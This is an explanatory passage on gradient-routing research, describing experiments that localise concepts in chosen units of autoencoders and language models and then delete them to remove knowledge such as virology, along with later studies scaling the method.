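The first experiment by Cloud and colleagues used an autoencoder for handwritten digits, with a code of 32 units. Digits from 0 to 4 could update the encoder only through the first 16 units, and digits from 5 to 9 only through the last 16. This is not enough to separate the digits, because units that learned from a 7 could still respond to a 3. An autoencoder trained on only one set of digits can reconstruct the other set fairly well. They therefore added a penalty on the absolute size of the activations, to make the two halves specialise.

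To test the separation, they trained a new decoder on each half of the code, leaving the code itself unchanged. The decoder for the last 16 numbers could reconstruct the digits 5 to 9 but produced almost the same blurred shape for all the others. The results, which hardly varied over 20 runs, are strong evidence that those 16 numbers lacked most of the information about the other digits. The experiment assigned groups of digits to groups of units, so it does not show that any digit had a unit of its own.

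A second experiment did use a single unit. In a language model with 303 million parameters, wherever the next token was " California", Cloud and colleagues blocked the gradient through every residual-stream coordinate except the first, in layers 6 to 18. After training, the output word vector most closely aligned with the first coordinate was " California", followed by two other forms of the word and then " Oregon", " Colorado" and " Texas", none of which had been routed. Adding a number to the coordinate made the model write about California.

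The unit had therefore acquired a broader concept than the researchers had chosen. Their explanation, which they call absorption, is that a feature learned from the chosen tokens also helps to predict related ones. Because the feature already reduces the error on those related tokens, the network is less likely to learn the same thing elsewhere. The ranking of words does not rule out information about California in other coordinates.

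This result confirms one implication of the symmetry argument, that changing the training updates can determine a concept's location even when the loss does not. It does not explain why concepts localise by themselves, because the researchers chose the coordinate.

Cloud and colleagues also used routing to make knowledge removable. They trained a small model on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests or trees. Before training, they added extra neurons to some MLPs. During training, they reduced or reversed the updates to the original neurons on selected tokens in the forest stories, and afterwards they deleted the extra neurons. When they had labelled only some of the forest stories, this removed more knowledge of the topic than training without the labelled stories did. It also made the model worse at modelling the other stories, increasingly so as more data was routed.

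A comparison with another method, DEMix, supports the idea of absorption. DEMix gives labelled forest stories their own MLPs, which are inactive for all other stories. When some forest stories were unlabelled, deleting those MLPs did not make the model worse at forest stories, because the ordinary MLPs had learned from the unlabelled ones. Routed neurons remain active for unlabelled stories, so they can reduce how much the rest of the model has to learn about forests.

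Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "RNA" and " vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 700 million parameters. They deleted these neurons, trained the model briefly on general text to repair the damage, and then retrained it on two texts about hazardous biology to test whether the knowledge comes back easily. The table shows how much the loss rose above its original value.

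| Test text | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| The same, without the 20 routed tokens | 1.638 | 0.171 |
| General web text | 1.939 | 0.032 |

The second row shows that the effect was not limited to the routed tokens. But deletion initially harmed performance on general text more than on biology, so these neurons were not used only for virology. The difference appeared only after more training, which included 32 steps on general text and two examples of hazardous biology. Some of the difference may therefore come from the additional training on general text rather than from localisation. Deleting the same neurons from a model trained without routing, then retraining it in the same way, would show how much.

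Later studies have reduced the method's harm to general performance and tested it on larger models. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. With the original form of gradient routing, the model's final loss only matched about what a model trained on weakly filtered data reached 20 per cent of the way through training. The paper's own variant, SGTM, removed biology with less damage to other knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) tested a related method, GRAM, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. One model isolated virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Isolation improved with scale, whereas SoLU's benefit was smallest in the largest model.

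*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extended routing to models with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised training. The method kept the original weights fixed and routed new learning into small added modules. A module can contain many units, so a behaviour can be isolated this way even if none of its concepts has a single neuron or direction.
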